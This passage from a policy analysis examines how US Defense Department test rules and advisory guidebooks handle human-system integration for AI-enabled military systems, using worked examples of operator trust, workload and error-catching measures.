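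- (e) Confidence between the user and the system, including the user's ability to interpret its decisions. Evidence could include a log of when soldiers let a truck proceed and when they took over, with their explanations of each stop.
- (f) The user's ability to recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. A truck could turn off the road without warning while testers time how long the soldiers take to notice and stop it.
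- (g) Instructions and resources for operating, maintaining and supporting the system. Mechanics who had no part in its development could try to repair a blinded sensor with only the tools and guide that the Army issues.
- (h) The operational effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming. Testers could compare the share of loads that arrive intact and on time with the results of a convoy that has a driver in every truck.

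The last item is the broadest and the least helpful to someone planning a test. It makes the team's effectiveness one factor in judging effectiveness, and the manual doesn't define human-machine teaming. The item is still useful because it directs attention to the mission. Two soldiers might use the display easily and predict each truck well, yet deliver less than ordinary drivers because they stop the convoy so often.

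The items on prediction and unexpected behavior come closest to what went wrong with the Patriot batteries in 2003. To test them properly, testers have to put operators in situations where the software fails. But a false classification does not always fit the wording of these items. If testers already know that a classifier confuses tarpaulins with launchers, the error is arguably expected, and it may happen well inside the performance envelope. Under the accuracy item, testers would count how often the classifier makes the error, but not how often the crew catches it. They would have to cover that under the items on interpretation or teaming, or add their own measure.

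Two other parts of paragraph 3.3.a also concern people. One requires testers to consider interpretability, the degree to which humans can interpret a model's decisions. The other covers the department's five ethical principles for AI. Under the glossary's definition of "responsible," both personnel and AI capabilities are to exercise appropriate judgment and care. This brings the directive's idea of judgment into tests of systems that are not weapons, but the manual gives no method for measuring it.

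### Measuring operators' minds and bodies

Under paragraph 3.1.b(4), testing will involve "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators to inform system development". Cognitive assessments could measure attention, memory or reaction time. Testers might give the convoy's supervisors a simple second task, such as answering radio calls, and measure how much more slowly they respond as more trucks join. Slower responses would suggest that supervising the trucks is using up their attention. Physiological assessments could record heart rate, eye movements or brain activity.

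Such measurements can reveal problems that operators do not report. A soldier may believe he is watching all six trucks, while an eye tracker shows he has not looked at the last one for five minutes. But a fast pulse can come from heat or fear as well as mental effort, so testers would have to compare the readings with how well the soldier does the job.

It is unclear how much these assessments count in the final judgment of a system. Their stated purpose is to inform development, so a test agency could pass the results to designers and leave them out of its evaluation. The eight human-machine items and the required contents of the test strategy both omit the assessments, although these require sensors, specialists and time with operators.

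### Workload, accuracy and confidence

In HSI, workload usually means the demands a task places on a person, but the workload item in Manual 5000.101 is meant "to measure how much work the system can handle". A test that followed this wording could show that the software can manage 20 trucks without examining whether two soldiers can supervise that many.

The sentence that mentions workload also refers to how quickly the system responds to user inputs, which puts the user outside the system. The items that follow also separate the two. This weakens a more generous reading, in which "system" includes the human throughout, as it does in the item on tasks. Under that reading, workload would cover the soldiers and the software together.

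Manual 5000.100, the AI manual's companion, fills this gap. Its measures of suitability include "user workload", in accordance with Instruction 5000.95 on HSI. The AI manual adds to those measures without replacing them, so a test strategy that covered only the software's capacity would not satisfy Manual 5000.100. Testers who worked from the AI manual alone could easily miss this requirement because its glossary has no entry for workload.

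The AI manual defines accuracy in two ways. In the human-machine list, it is how often the system correctly performs its assigned tasks, while the glossary defines it for AI as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications a model makes on a specific dataset. A program could cite the glossary and submit a laboratory score where the list calls for field evidence.

Accuracy can mislead even as a measure of the model when the target is rare. Suppose the drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers. The classifier flags 40 vehicles, eight of which are launchers. It has missed two launchers and raised 32 false alarms, for a total of 34 errors and an accuracy of 96.6 percent. A program that labeled every vehicle harmless would find no launchers but would be 99 percent accurate.

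For this reason, test strategies must include model metrics such as precision and recall alongside accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers, and recall is the share of launchers that the model flags:

- Precision = 8 / (8 + 32) = 20 percent.
- Recall = 8 / (8 + 2) = 80 percent.

The useless program can be identified by its recall, which is zero. The first classifier's low precision is a problem for its crew, which sees four false alarms for every real one and may start to dismiss them all. If the crew dismisses half of the real alerts, the crew and the model together find only 40 percent of the launchers (0.8 × 0.5), but the model's recall is still 80 percent and its other two metrics are also unchanged. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, writes more generally that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

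The companion manual, 5000.100, guards against this better than the AI manual's glossary does. It requires measures of effectiveness to include "mission-focused performance" in a realistic environment with operational users. A laboratory score alone cannot meet that requirement, and the AI manual's rule on testing the complete system supports the same conclusion.

The wording on confidence leaves a larger gap. Testers are to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but the confidence doesn't have to be justified. Suppose one crew accepts all 40 of the classifier's alerts, while another checks the video and accepts seven of the eight real alerts and four of the 32 false ones. The first crew shows more confidence, but most commanders would probably prefer the second crew's results, with one fewer launcher found and 28 fewer false alarms accepted.

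Manual 5000.100 lists "user trust in the system" but does not require that trust to match the system's performance. Its measures of situational awareness and capacity for responsible use come closer to assessing that match. A tester could combine them with the AI manual's items on prediction and unexpected behavior to determine whether operators have calibrated trust, which the department's advisory guidance discusses. Neither manual requires this combination, and the AI manual's glossary does not define trust or confidence.

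### Pass marks and sufficient evidence

Manual 5000.101 sets no pass marks for human-machine performance, such as a maximum workload, a minimum rate of caught errors or a time limit for taking over from the software. One reason may be that the methods for measuring this performance are still immature. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) described the department's models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as not yet "comprehensive or mature". A single limit would also make little sense for systems as different as a truck convoy and a ship's radar room.

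Each program could still set its own limits before the test. The manual already describes something similar for the AI model, which developers may retrain until it meets the program's performance requirements. It has no equivalent step for the crew, such as changing the display or the operators' training until they catch errors at a required rate.

A program could set such a limit in the "integrated decision support key", which every test strategy includes under Manual 5000.100. The key matches each decision about the program with the measures and criteria that the system needs to meet first. An entry for the convoy might require soldiers to stop nine out of ten misrouted trucks within five seconds before the Army buys more. The program's requirements could contain the same figure, and the manual treats testers' input to those requirements as critical. If neither contains a figure, testers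 can report the soldiers' performance but have no agreed standard to compare it with.

Test agencies must also define adequacy criteria, which determine whether a test has produced enough evidence, regardless of how well the system performed. The AI manual gives two examples: how closely the test data represent the real environment, and how much they differ from the training data. It gives no example for how many crews a test should include, how experienced they should be or how many errors they should face.

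If crews catch all ten errors that testers stage, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This limit is the miss rate *p* at which crews would have a 5 percent chance of catching all *n* errors, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. With 60 staged errors and no misses, the limit drops to about 5 percent. The calculation treats each error as an independent trial, but real crews soon learn that testers are planting errors and may watch more closely than they would in routine operations.

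The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, with unfamiliar examples as well as ones like those in training. This prevents a program from passing because its model was trained on the test data. The manual has no comparable rule to stop a crew from rehearsing the scenarios it will face in the test.

### Exceptions and the case for flexibility

DOT&E reviews and approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101 and "procedural deviations" from it for systems on the oversight list. The manual gives no criteria for granting them. A program might ask to replace a crewed trial with a simulation, and DOT&E would decide on the merits.

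For systems off the list, the manual does not specify who may approve a departure from it. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment enforces the manual where that official is the milestone decision authority, the person who decides whether a program moves to its next phase. For other programs, the military departments and agencies are responsible for following it. Under Manual 5000.100, the milestone decision authority approves the test strategy of any program off the list, so the same person decides whether the plan for testing the human-machine team is good enough and whether the program should go ahead.

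DOT&E's public statements explain some of this flexibility. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023), a briefing given 14 months before the manual appeared, set out the aim of a "single, flexible, scalable" framework based on risk. Kristen Alexander, then DOT&E's chief learning and AI officer, warned that the services might field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests, and she listed defining adequacy as a research priority. DOT&E planned to try the framework first on uncrewed underwater vehicles, then revise it and apply it again.

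The finished rules take the same approach, requiring programs to use a risk assessment to decide how much independent testing they need. According to Manual 5000.100, relevant factors may include the system's complexity, the degree of user engagement and how far earlier tests reflected real operations. A tool that sorts maintenance records could need much less testing than the truck convoy. But Alexander's research priorities did not mention operators or human-machine teaming, which may help to explain why the manual gives more guidance on datasets than on crews.

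DOT&E's question-and-answer document for programs, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, explains why the office replaced the Director's guidance memos with manuals. Manuals carry more authority, last from one Director to the next and apply to the whole test community, including programs off the oversight list. They also assign responsibilities, which makes it easier to hold people to account. DOT&E left the details to guidebooks because it can update them as technology changes. That is a sound reason to keep methods out of a manual, but none of these reasons explains why the AI manual does not require each program to set a standard for its operators.

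According to DOT&E, the rules apply to new programs, and to existing programs when they next update their test strategies. If a strategy was already going through approval when the rules appeared, DOT&E would try to apply their intent without significantly affecting the program's cost, schedule or performance. It would start with the parts of the policy that were easiest to carry out and would have the most effect on testing, while it developed guidebooks for the more ambitious parts. DOT&E did not specify which group the human-machine items belonged to. A program with an old test strategy may therefore comply without having a teaming evaluation strategy.

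DOT&E also expects operational testers to use more of the manufacturers' own test data, including data on AI components, as long as DOT&E has confirmed that the data are representative. It acknowledges that company tests often lack operational realism. These tests can show how a model handles thousands of images, but they are a poor source of data on most of the eight human-machine items unless typical soldiers took part.

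## The advisory guidance: CDAO's thirteen concepts and the 2025 test guidebooks

DOT&E's manual for AI lists what testers should learn about operators but leaves most of the methods to advisory documents. The most relevant is CDAO's HSI framework, which dates from April 2024, about eight months before the manual took effect. CDAO says the framework is not binding policy, so programs don't have to follow it.

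The framework is one of four that CDAO (2024) announced that May. The other three cover the AI model on its own, the integration of the model into a larger system, and operational testing. All four are guidance for the test strategy, so they deal more with what a program should commit to and fund than with how to run a trial.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarizes the four. It is also advisory and comes from the office that oversees developmental testing under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

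### Thirteen concepts in three groups

CDAO arranges its advice on operators around the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making by the American military strategist John Boyd. A drone crew, for example, sees an alert about a vehicle, works out what it means at that place and time, chooses whether to accept it, and then reports the vehicle or sends the drone back for another look. With AI, software takes part in every stage, so a bad report may come from the software, the crew or the exchange of information between them.

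The framework sorts thirteen concepts by the stage they affect most and recommends a commitment for each.

| Stage | Concept | Recommended commitment in the test strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Assess what users believe about the system and how well those beliefs let them predict its behavior |
| Observe and orient | Boundary awareness | Evaluate users' knowledge of the system's limits |
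| Observe and orient | Situational awareness | Measure users' grasp of their surroundings by more than self-report, but promise this only if the resources exist |
| Observe and orient | Information quality: objectivity | Compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information with users' needs across operating conditions |
| Observe and orient | Information quality: utility | Test in both developmental and operational trials whether the information helps users complete their tasks |
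| Observe and orient | Information quality: interpretability | Measure in operational trials whether users understand the information, including during realistic spikes in workload |
| Observe and orient | Explainable AI | State which definition the test uses, and measure how explanations affect decisions and mission performance |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Measure trust across operating conditions and evaluate its calibration against system performance |
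| Decide | Emergence | Pay for free-play testing and follow up any emergent behavior |
| Decide | Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits |
| Act | Function allocation | Require the program to submit its division of tasks for evaluation |
| Act | Usability | Evaluate each subsystem in developmental trials and the whole system of systems in operational ones |
| Act | Training quality | Assess training on representative users |

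More than half of the concepts concern what users understand before they make a decision. The groups overlap, however. Workload appears under "decide", but an overloaded crew also observes badly, so CDAO wants testers to check whether information is easy to understand during busy periods.

Some of the commitments are stricter than they look. CDAO uses "explainable AI" to mean software that gives operators the causal reasons for its output in a form they can understand. It recommends measuring how the explanations affect decisions, not just whether crews like them. This could reveal harmful explanations, such as a highlighted shape on a farm truck that convinces the crew that the truck is a missile launcher.

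### Mental models and boundary awareness

A mental model is a user's working idea of how a system behaves. CDAO recommends testing both what users believe about the system and how well they can predict its behavior, because a user can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Testers can easily score a crew's predictions of the classifier's errors, but ordinary missions make poor test material. If the vehicle classifier labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, a crew that always expects a correct label will be right 95 percent of the time without understanding the classifier. A tester could instead choose 20 images that the classifier labels correctly and 20 that it mislabels, hide the labels, and ask the crew which ones the classifier will get wrong. A crew that always expects a correct label would score 50 percent, so a score of 80 percent would reflect some knowledge of the classifier's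 weaknesses.

People usually reveal their mental models in conversation. A crew might expect errors at night because it thinks the camera works poorly in the dark, but the real cause could be that the developers used few training images of vehicles with their headlights on. The crew's predictions would be right on most night missions but wrong on a foggy morning when every driver has the headlights on. Testing only on night missions would miss the crew's mistake, but a short interview might reveal it.

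Boundary awareness is knowing where the system stops working well. Before a mission, a tester could give the crew a list of conditions, such as dust, snow, low sun and vehicles under tarpaulins, and ask which ones make the labels unreliable. The tester would then compare the answers with earlier developmental test results. CDAO's recommendation would add the measure of operators' knowledge that Directive 3000.09's training rules lack.

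Testers can score a crew's awareness of the system's limits only if they know those limits themselves. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that some machine-learning models are brittle, meaning that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. A crew can remember that labels are unreliable in heavy dust, but probably not that the classifier fails on certain combinations of paint, shadow and camera angle, even if testers have found them all. A warning on the display would help more with such limits than a better memory, and a poor score for boundary awareness may be due more to the design than to the crew.

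### Trust and reliance

CDAO separates trust, the belief that one can depend on a system, from reliance, the use of the system in vulnerable or uncertain situations. Trust doesn't always predict reliance, since a tired crew may go along with a classifier it distrusts and another crew may check every label from one it likes. Trust is calibrated when reliance matches the system's performance, so testers need to record reliance and performance in each set of conditions.

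In clear weather, for example, the classifier might label 95 of 100 vehicles correctly while the crew accepts 94 of the labels. In dust it labels only 60 correctly, but the crew still accepts 92. The crew's reliance is appropriate in clear weather but far too high in dust.

Testers should also record which labels the crew accepts, because comparing overall rates can't distinguish a crew that recognizes correct labels from one that guesses. A crew that accepted 60 of the 100 dust labels at random would match the classifier's 60% accuracy, but about 36 of those labels would be correct and 24 wrong. A crew that knew what to look for might also accept 60, of which 55 were correct and five were wrong.

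The Department of Defense's AI guidebook adds that people vary widely in how they respond to AI. Some tend to trust a system too much (automation bias) and others too little (algorithm aversion). A program can respond by training users or restricting who may become one. It can also choose a different design, since some may produce less variation between users. For example, crews might accept an average of 60 dust labels on each of two displays, but range from 55 to 65 on the first and from 25 to 95 on the second. Most commanders would prefer the first display, but a test that reported only averages would not show the difference.

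DOT&E's manual requires much less on this point. A tester following only its item on "the existence of confidence" could fly the planned missions in whatever weather occurred, ask the crews afterwards how confident they felt and whether they understood the labels, and report that confidence existed.

A tester following CDAO's framework would have to start earlier, by learning in which conditions the classifier performs well and badly, and would schedule missions in both. Someone would have to establish what each vehicle really was, so that testers could tell whether the crew had good reason to accept a label or was just lucky. The software would have to log each time the crew accepted a label, rejected it or went back to the video. The crew's high confidence in the classifier in dust would satisfy the manual's wording, but under the framework it would count as a fault in the display or the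 training.

### When the test orders crews to use the system

Crews' reliance on a classifier is partly a choice, but they often don't have that choice during tests. Testers have limited flying hours and want as much data on the classifier as they can get, so they may order crews to run every video through it. The log will then show that crews used the classifier on every mission, even if they thought it was useless, because it measures whether they followed the test plan.

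A crew ordered to switch on the classifier may still be free to look at the video, ask for a second pass or overrule the label, and testers can record how often and how quickly it does so. But if the order also requires the crew to act on the labels, testers can measure almost nothing about reliance.

Making the classifier optional solves that problem but creates another. Crews will tend to switch it on when they expect it to work, perhaps over open roads in good light, and search by eye when the picture is confusing. If testers compare missions with and without the classifier, they will partly be comparing easy missions with hard ones, and the software will look better than it is.

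Testers can avoid this problem by assigning missions at random to three groups. Crews in the first group have no classifier, crews in the second must use it, and crews in the third may choose. Comparing the first two groups gives a fair estimate of what the software contributes when everyone uses it. The third group shows when crews choose to rely on it. If the third group does better than the second, the crews' decisions about when to use the classifier are improving results. This design needs more crews and flying hours, so the team writing the test strategy has to request them well in advance.

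Commanders in the field can also order crews to use a system. If a unit plans to make the classifier compulsory, a trial that lets crews switch it off will overstate their freedom. It is more useful to measure whether crews can still catch the classifier's errors when they have to work with it.

### Workload and function allocation

In CDAO's framework, workload means the demands on the warfighter, not the system's capacity as in DOT&E's manual.

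CDAO recommends measuring workload in "off-nominal" conditions, when something has gone wrong, as well as in normal ones. For the two soldiers supervising a convoy of uncrewed trucks, this could be a lost radio link at the moment when one truck stops at a flooded crossing. The delivery may depend on such a moment, but an average over the mission can hide it. If supervision takes up 20 percent of a soldier's attention for 55 minutes and 95 percent for the other five, the average for the hour is only about 26 percent.

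Safety limits how far testers can follow CDAO's advice. They cannot responsibly overload soldiers who are in charge of heavy trucks on a real road, so the most demanding cases probably belong in a simulator. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook also advises that human monitoring must stay effective under fatigue and boredom, as well as under high workload. A 20-minute trial full of staged emergencies would not test the effects of boredom. To find out whether a soldier notices the only fault in a four-hour drive, testers may have to wait nearly four hours before introducing it.

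Function allocation is the division of tasks between people and software. CDAO recommends that programs submit their function allocation for evaluation as part of the system's assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is fit for its purpose. The Patriot system's developers might have benefited from similar guidance, because writing down the allocation forces a program to name who has to notice a misclassified aircraft and what information that person will have.

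A list of tasks can still be too simple for newer systems, in which responsibility moves back and forth between the person and the software. The AI guidebook gives the example of a person and an AI-managed sensor watching a large area. They may split the area or share it, the split may change during the mission, and either the person or the software may decide when it changes. A useful allocation would state what triggers a handover, how the person learns of it and who is responsible until it is complete. Testers could then interrupt a handover and check whether the area being handed over is still being watched.

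### Linking behavior, surveys and interviews

Under CDAO's approach, testers measure these concepts by triangulation, combining observed behavior, survey answers and interviews and linking all of them to the same mission outcome. Behavior shows what operators did, a survey gives comparable answers from many people, and an interview can uncover a reason that nobody thought to put in the survey.

In a trial of the vehicle classifier, the outcome might be the share of missile launchers that crews report within five minutes. The crews do badly in dust. The logs show that they dismissed correct alerts within two seconds, which suggests that they distrusted the software. But in the survey, the crews rate their trust in it as high. In interviews, they explain that the screen uses the same icon for new alerts and repeats. They say they mistook new alerts for repeats in dust, when the classifier keeps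 losing and finding the same vehicles.

The fix is to add a second icon. The program might have run a course to raise the crews' trust if it had seen only the logs, or concluded that trust was fine and retrained the model if it had seen only the survey.

Before the trial, testers have to plan how they will link operators' answers to the logs, including which crew gave each answer, on which mission and in what conditions. Operators surveyed at the end of a week have to average over dozens of events, so answers to a few questions straight after each mission will be easier to match with the logs. Surveys and interviews both depend on what operators notice and are willing to admit, so agreement between them adds less than agreement between either one and the logs. This is presumably why CDAO wants measures of situational awareness that go beyond self-report, since an operator who has missed a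 vehicle cannot report having missed it.

### Representative users, free play and realistic missions

CDAO advises programs to assess training with representative warfighters instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, which are hand-picked teams with unusual skill or preparation. The same advice makes sense for most of the other concepts. The limits on company employees in Instruction 5000.98 would not exclude a golden crew made up entirely of soldiers. Such a crew may have used the prototype for a year and know its faults. Its results would help designers see what the system can do with expert users, but they would be a poor guide to how a new unit will perform after a two-week course.

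If the service plans to select operators carefully, a representative test crew should come from people who would pass the selection, so it doesn't have to be average. The service then has to maintain that standard after it fields the system.

CDAO proposes free play to address emergence, which is behavior that people cannot readily predict from the parts of a system. The operators and the opposing force act as they choose, and they and the software respond to one another, so events are less predictable than in a scripted trial. Soldiers annoyed by constant stops might learn to approve every route change without reading it. An opposing team might discover that a sheet hung across the road halts the convoy, and use one to hold the trucks in place. Neither problem lies in the software alone, and a script would include them only if its author had already thought of them.

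But free play rarely produces the same event twice, so CDAO recommends following up on whatever emerges. Testers who see the trick with the sheet once could turn it into a scripted trial and repeat it with ten crews to find out how often it works. That requires spare range time for events nobody can predict, which is hard to justify in a budget.

CDAO's companion framework on operational testing argues more broadly for realism. It uses "operational testing" to mean any testing under realistic mission conditions, from early development onward, whereas the law uses the term for formal field tests. It identifies five difficulties that AI makes worse: finding resources, generalizing from the test to the field, working out what causes good or bad performance, detecting new threats, and tracking changes in performance over time.

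According to the Department of Defense's summary, CDAO considers current test methods insufficient because they assume that a few test points can predict how a system will perform. An AI-enabled system may do well at two points and fail between them, so it needs more test points, but crews and range time are scarce. CDAO suggests automating tests to stretch limited resources, and concentrating on unusual cases and conditions that the training data barely cover. A program could do both by automatically running thousands of images through a classifier, identifying the errors that would matter most in a mission, and spending its time with crews on those.

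According to the same summary, simulations can make early tests more realistic but are not yet ready for full mission-informed testing of AI, and those the department accredited for conventional systems will probably need new validation. A program that relies heavily on simulation to evaluate teaming should expect questions about whether the simulation is good enough.

### Testing after fielding

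CDAO advises programs to plan and pay for tests that continue after a system enters service. Emergent behavior may increase as systems interact with one another and with more users in real operations. Users may also become less engaged in their work as software takes over their tasks. CDAO therefore suggests that programs consider evaluating both the system and its users after fielding as part of their test strategies, and that they update training as the system's behavior changes.

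A software update can improve the model but make the team worse, so the users need a fresh evaluation too. Before the update, the classifier makes five errors in every 100 labels, mostly on tarpaulins. The crew knows about tarpaulins and catches 80 percent of the errors, so one gets through. After the update, the classifier makes only three errors, but they involve long shadows, which the crew has never learned to distrust. If the crew catches 30 percent of them, about two get through (3 × 0.7 = 2.1).

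The companion framework recommends continuous monitoring after fielding, along with performance thresholds that trigger intervention. It also suggests releasing a system in phases, to selected users or with limited functions. If the program sets thresholds only for the model, the update in this example would count as a success. A threshold for errors that reach the final report would catch the decline, but someone would have to check a sample of reports against what was on the ground.

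### Missing measures and missing sequels

CDAO lists state-of-the-art measurements for each recommended action, but notes that in several cases new survey scales still need to be developed. It also acknowledges that no "off-the-shelf" measurements exist for explainable AI or emergence. A program that commits to measuring either one will have to develop and validate a method, and should allow time for this in its schedule.

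The advice on situational awareness is even more cautious. Good measures go beyond asking operators what they noticed. For example, testers might freeze a simulation, ask operators where each vehicle is, and compare their answers with the vehicles' actual positions. Because this takes equipment and preparation, CDAO advises against promising it in a test strategy without adequate resources. The advice is honest, but it gives a program with a small budget an official reason to leave the measure out. Manual 5000.100 still requires measures of situational awareness, so such a program would probably use self-reports, which are cheaper but which CDAO considers inadequate on their own.

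When CDAO announced the frameworks, it called them a first step and promised guidebooks, codebooks and in-depth analyses of specialized subjects. Slides in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) show further work on test plans to explain existing techniques and develop new ones. They also show products such as software repositories and guides for common tasks, and a plan to empower testers "by implementing best practices as policy".

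There is little public sign of these sequels for HSI. In July 2026, CDAO's resource page *Testing and Evaluation* listed the four frameworks from 2024 and the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which provides software for testing models. It listed no detailed guide to HSI test plans and no templates, though CDAO may have released them elsewhere or only inside the department. The page also offered six self-assessment questions for organizations adopting AI, on subjects such as metrics, component testing and monitoring, but none mentioned users. On the public evidence, CDAO has given more practical help with testing models than with testing the people who work with them.

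### What the February 2025 guidebook adds

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook fills part of this gap for developmental testers. Its most useful advice on operators is that a program can evaluate the human factors of a proposed concept of employment, the plan for how people will use the system, before choosing an AI model. If the plan for the truck convoy has two soldiers watching twelve video feeds, testers can put two soldiers in front of twelve recorded videos and see how much they miss. The guidebook warns that if people cannot work with the model in the way the plan requires, the program will have to redesign the system even when the model performs as intended.

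Its treatment of human-machine teaming is more tentative. Testers already have established ways to assess a person's stress and workload or a machine's accuracy. Metrics for the quality of the team, in the guidebook's words, "are still evolving". It proposes three areas in which to look for them:

- Team perspective combines what the person and the machine each know. A drone pilot may see smoke on the horizon while the software holds a radar track, and the team is in trouble if neither has both. One possible measure is whether the information that each of them needs is readily available and predictable.
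- Cooperative behavior covers how control passes between them, how each affects the other's actions, and whether they keep working toward the same objective.
- Resourcing covers what each needs to keep going under stress, such as power and cooling for the machine and a manageable mental load for the person. The guidebook treats attention as a resource of the whole team and recommends instruments that show where it is going.

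According to the guidebook, researchers have extensively studied metrics for the first two areas but have done relatively little work on the link between resources and the team's effectiveness. A tester can therefore measure a soldier's mental load quite well but may still be unable to predict how much a heavier load will harm the mission.

With so few test points, a team may also succeed for a reason that will not hold elsewhere, and the guidebook advises testers to check whether the team made its decisions for valid reasons. This means recording how the algorithm reached its output, and it may mean using instruments to measure people's performance under heavy workload or stress. The guidebook notes that a program would have to write such measurements into the contract, which might also need to require the government to supply "typical end users". Otherwise, the program may reach its first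 prototype without suitable users to test it or a way to record what they do.

#### The operator as a safety device

Some designs pair a machine-learning model with a more dependable but less capable alternative. A monitor decides in real time whether to trust the model and, if not, switches to the alternative. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook calls this runtime assurance, and either the monitor or the alternative may be a person. When a person is the alternative, the guidebook advises testers to check for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. When a person is the monitor, it recommends measuring how late information arrives.

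A worked example shows how small the margins can be. A truck moving at 10 meters per second turns toward a ditch 50 meters away. The video reaches the soldier half a second late, the soldier takes two seconds to notice and press the stop button, and the command takes another half second to arrive. By then the truck has covered 30 meters. If it needs 15 more to brake, it stops five meters short of the ditch. If the soldier is bored and takes one second longer, the truck travels another ten meters and ends up in the ditch, even though the design would have passed a test with an alert soldier.

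Evidence of this kind may be necessary before operational testing begins. Service members cannot take part until safety authorities have issued the required documents. According to the guidebook, programs should expect those authorities to want evidence that operational personnel can identify unintended behavior and stop it promptly. Much of that evidence will therefore have to come from simulators and controlled developmental trials. This gives programs a practical reason to involve operators early, which the binding rules do not always provide.

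#### How the guidebook reads Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook usefully goes beyond the directive on human judgment. It advises that the requirement to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment will have to become "a testable hypothesis", but it does not supply one. For example, a program might hypothesize that trained crews will cancel at least nine out of ten staged engagements against the wrong target before the weapon fires. The figure is debatable, but a trial could show whether the crews met it.

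The guidebook also warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans". This wording doesn't specify whether the system must match the best person or an average one, or whether it must match that person's best or usual performance, so a contractor and a tester could interpret it differently and both be right.

The guidebook is wrong about which programs need senior review. It describes the reviews before development and before fielding as "mandatory for all" programs with AI-enabled or machine-learning systems. The directive requires senior review only for certain autonomous weapons, and an advisory guidebook cannot extend that requirement. A test team that relied on this passage might plan for a review that will never happen, and assume that top officials will examine its evidence about operators when nobody outside the program will ask for it.

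The guidebook leaves emerging problems with generative AI to future releases. DOT&E's manual also excludes generative AI, so neither document's specialized parts cover the operators of a military chatbot.

### The September 2025 guidebook and systems that act on their own

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act independently in the physical world, including those that work with human teammates. It leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, and the automation of tasks on systems that people operate. It therefore applies to the truck convoy but not the vehicle classifier.

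The guidebook starts from the premise that when a system takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user toward the designer, the developer and the tester. A driver who sees a child in the road can make up for a poor warning light, but the soldiers supervising six trucks may not be looking at the right one. The design therefore has to be safe without them, and the tester has to verify this in advance.

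The operator remains part of the test after that shift. Operators who seldom intervene get little practice, and the situations that require them to step in are likely to be the difficult ones. The guidebook has separate sections on the challenges of human-autonomy teaming and on methods and measures for team performance, each taking up about four of its roughly 180 pages. It lists the department's immature teaming models and measures among the main difficulties of testing autonomy, along with poorly defined requirements and software whose inner workings testers cannot see.

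This admission came nine months after DOT&E's manual began requiring a teaming evaluation strategy. Programs must therefore evaluate teams before the department has settled on how to do it. They can still measure the parts that testers understand well, such as reaction times, missed errors and workload, and connect them to the mission. But there is no accepted score for a good team, so each program has to explain why its own measures are the right ones.

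The guidebook's policy chapter has sections on Directive 3000.09 and the older Instruction 5000.89, but none on DOT&E's manual or the newer Instruction 5000.98. A developmental tester who used the chapter as a checklist could finish a program's early trials without learning that operational testers will later need data on eight human-machine items.

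## The three texts applied to one invented system

Suppose the Army wants an armored vehicle with a remotely operated gun and a crew of three: a commander, a gunner and a driver. A classifier trained by supervised learning scans the vehicle's camera video and puts a red box around anything it labels a hostile vehicle. The gunner examines the boxed vehicle through the gun sight, and the commander approves or rejects it as a target. The crew can also select vehicles the classifier missed. The gun cannot fire at anything the commander has not approved. All the figures for this vehicle are invented.

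### Which rules apply

This classifier, unlike the one on the unarmed drone, is part of a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 covers it. The Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows for "cuing potential targets to operators", as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to engage. The vehicle fits that definition, so it is exempt from senior review, although the program should document why.

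The weapon's category depends on how the Army intends it to work. A commander who approves every red box without looking has still selected each target in the formal sense, so a bad test result would not make the vehicle an autonomous weapon or trigger senior review. If a software update added a mode in which the gun fired at boxed vehicles without approval, the vehicle would become an autonomous weapon and need senior review unless another exemption applied, because the directive's review also covers modifications of existing weapons.

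DOT&E's manual on AI applies because the classifier uses supervised learning. The manual also requires operational test plans to satisfy Directive 3000.09 where that directive applies. This gives testers a reason to examine whether crews can exercise judgment over force, even though no senior official will ask for the evidence. CDAO's framework is advisory, so the program chooses how much of it to adopt.

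A new armored vehicle would probably cost enough to be on the oversight list, but a project that only added the classifier to an existing vehicle might not.

### Drafting the human-system part of the test strategy

The draft strategy calls for ten crews from ordinary units. Each must have completed the two-week course the Army plans to give every crew, and none may have worked on the prototype. The strategy has to reserve their time now, because a unit is unlikely to have ten crews to spare unless it sets soldiers aside a year ahead.

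Each crew faces 40 vehicles in routine conditions and another 40 in a workload surge. In the routine scenario, the classifier's alerts arrive about ten minutes apart. In the surge, the same number of alerts arrive within ten minutes, while the commander answers radio calls and the driver moves away from artillery fire. Half the crews do the surge first, so that practice favors neither condition.

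Testers run both scenarios in a simulator, using recorded video chosen so that the classifier's results are the same in both. In each scenario, a crew sees ten hostile vehicles and 30 others, and the classifier flags nine of the hostile ones and three of the others. A smaller trial on a range, with the gun unloaded, checks whether crews behave in the real vehicle as they do in the simulator. The strategy also includes runs with the classifier switched off, since crews might make more mistakes in a surge with any equipment.

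Some of the scenes need to include vehicles whose status depends on more than their appearance. A classifier trained on labeled pictures can learn what an enemy truck looks like, but it cannot determine from the truck's shape that its occupants are surrendering or that friendly troops captured it that morning. The crew has to notice these things, and the strategy's division of tasks should make that clear.

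| Step | Software | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Scans the video and boxes vehicles it labels hostile | The gunner looks for vehicles that the software has missed |
| Identify | Shows the label and the image | The gunner checks the vehicle's type and what it is doing |
| Select | Does nothing until the commander decides | The commander approves or rejects the target |
| Engage | Tracks the approved target | The gunner fires, and either the gunner or the commander can cancel |

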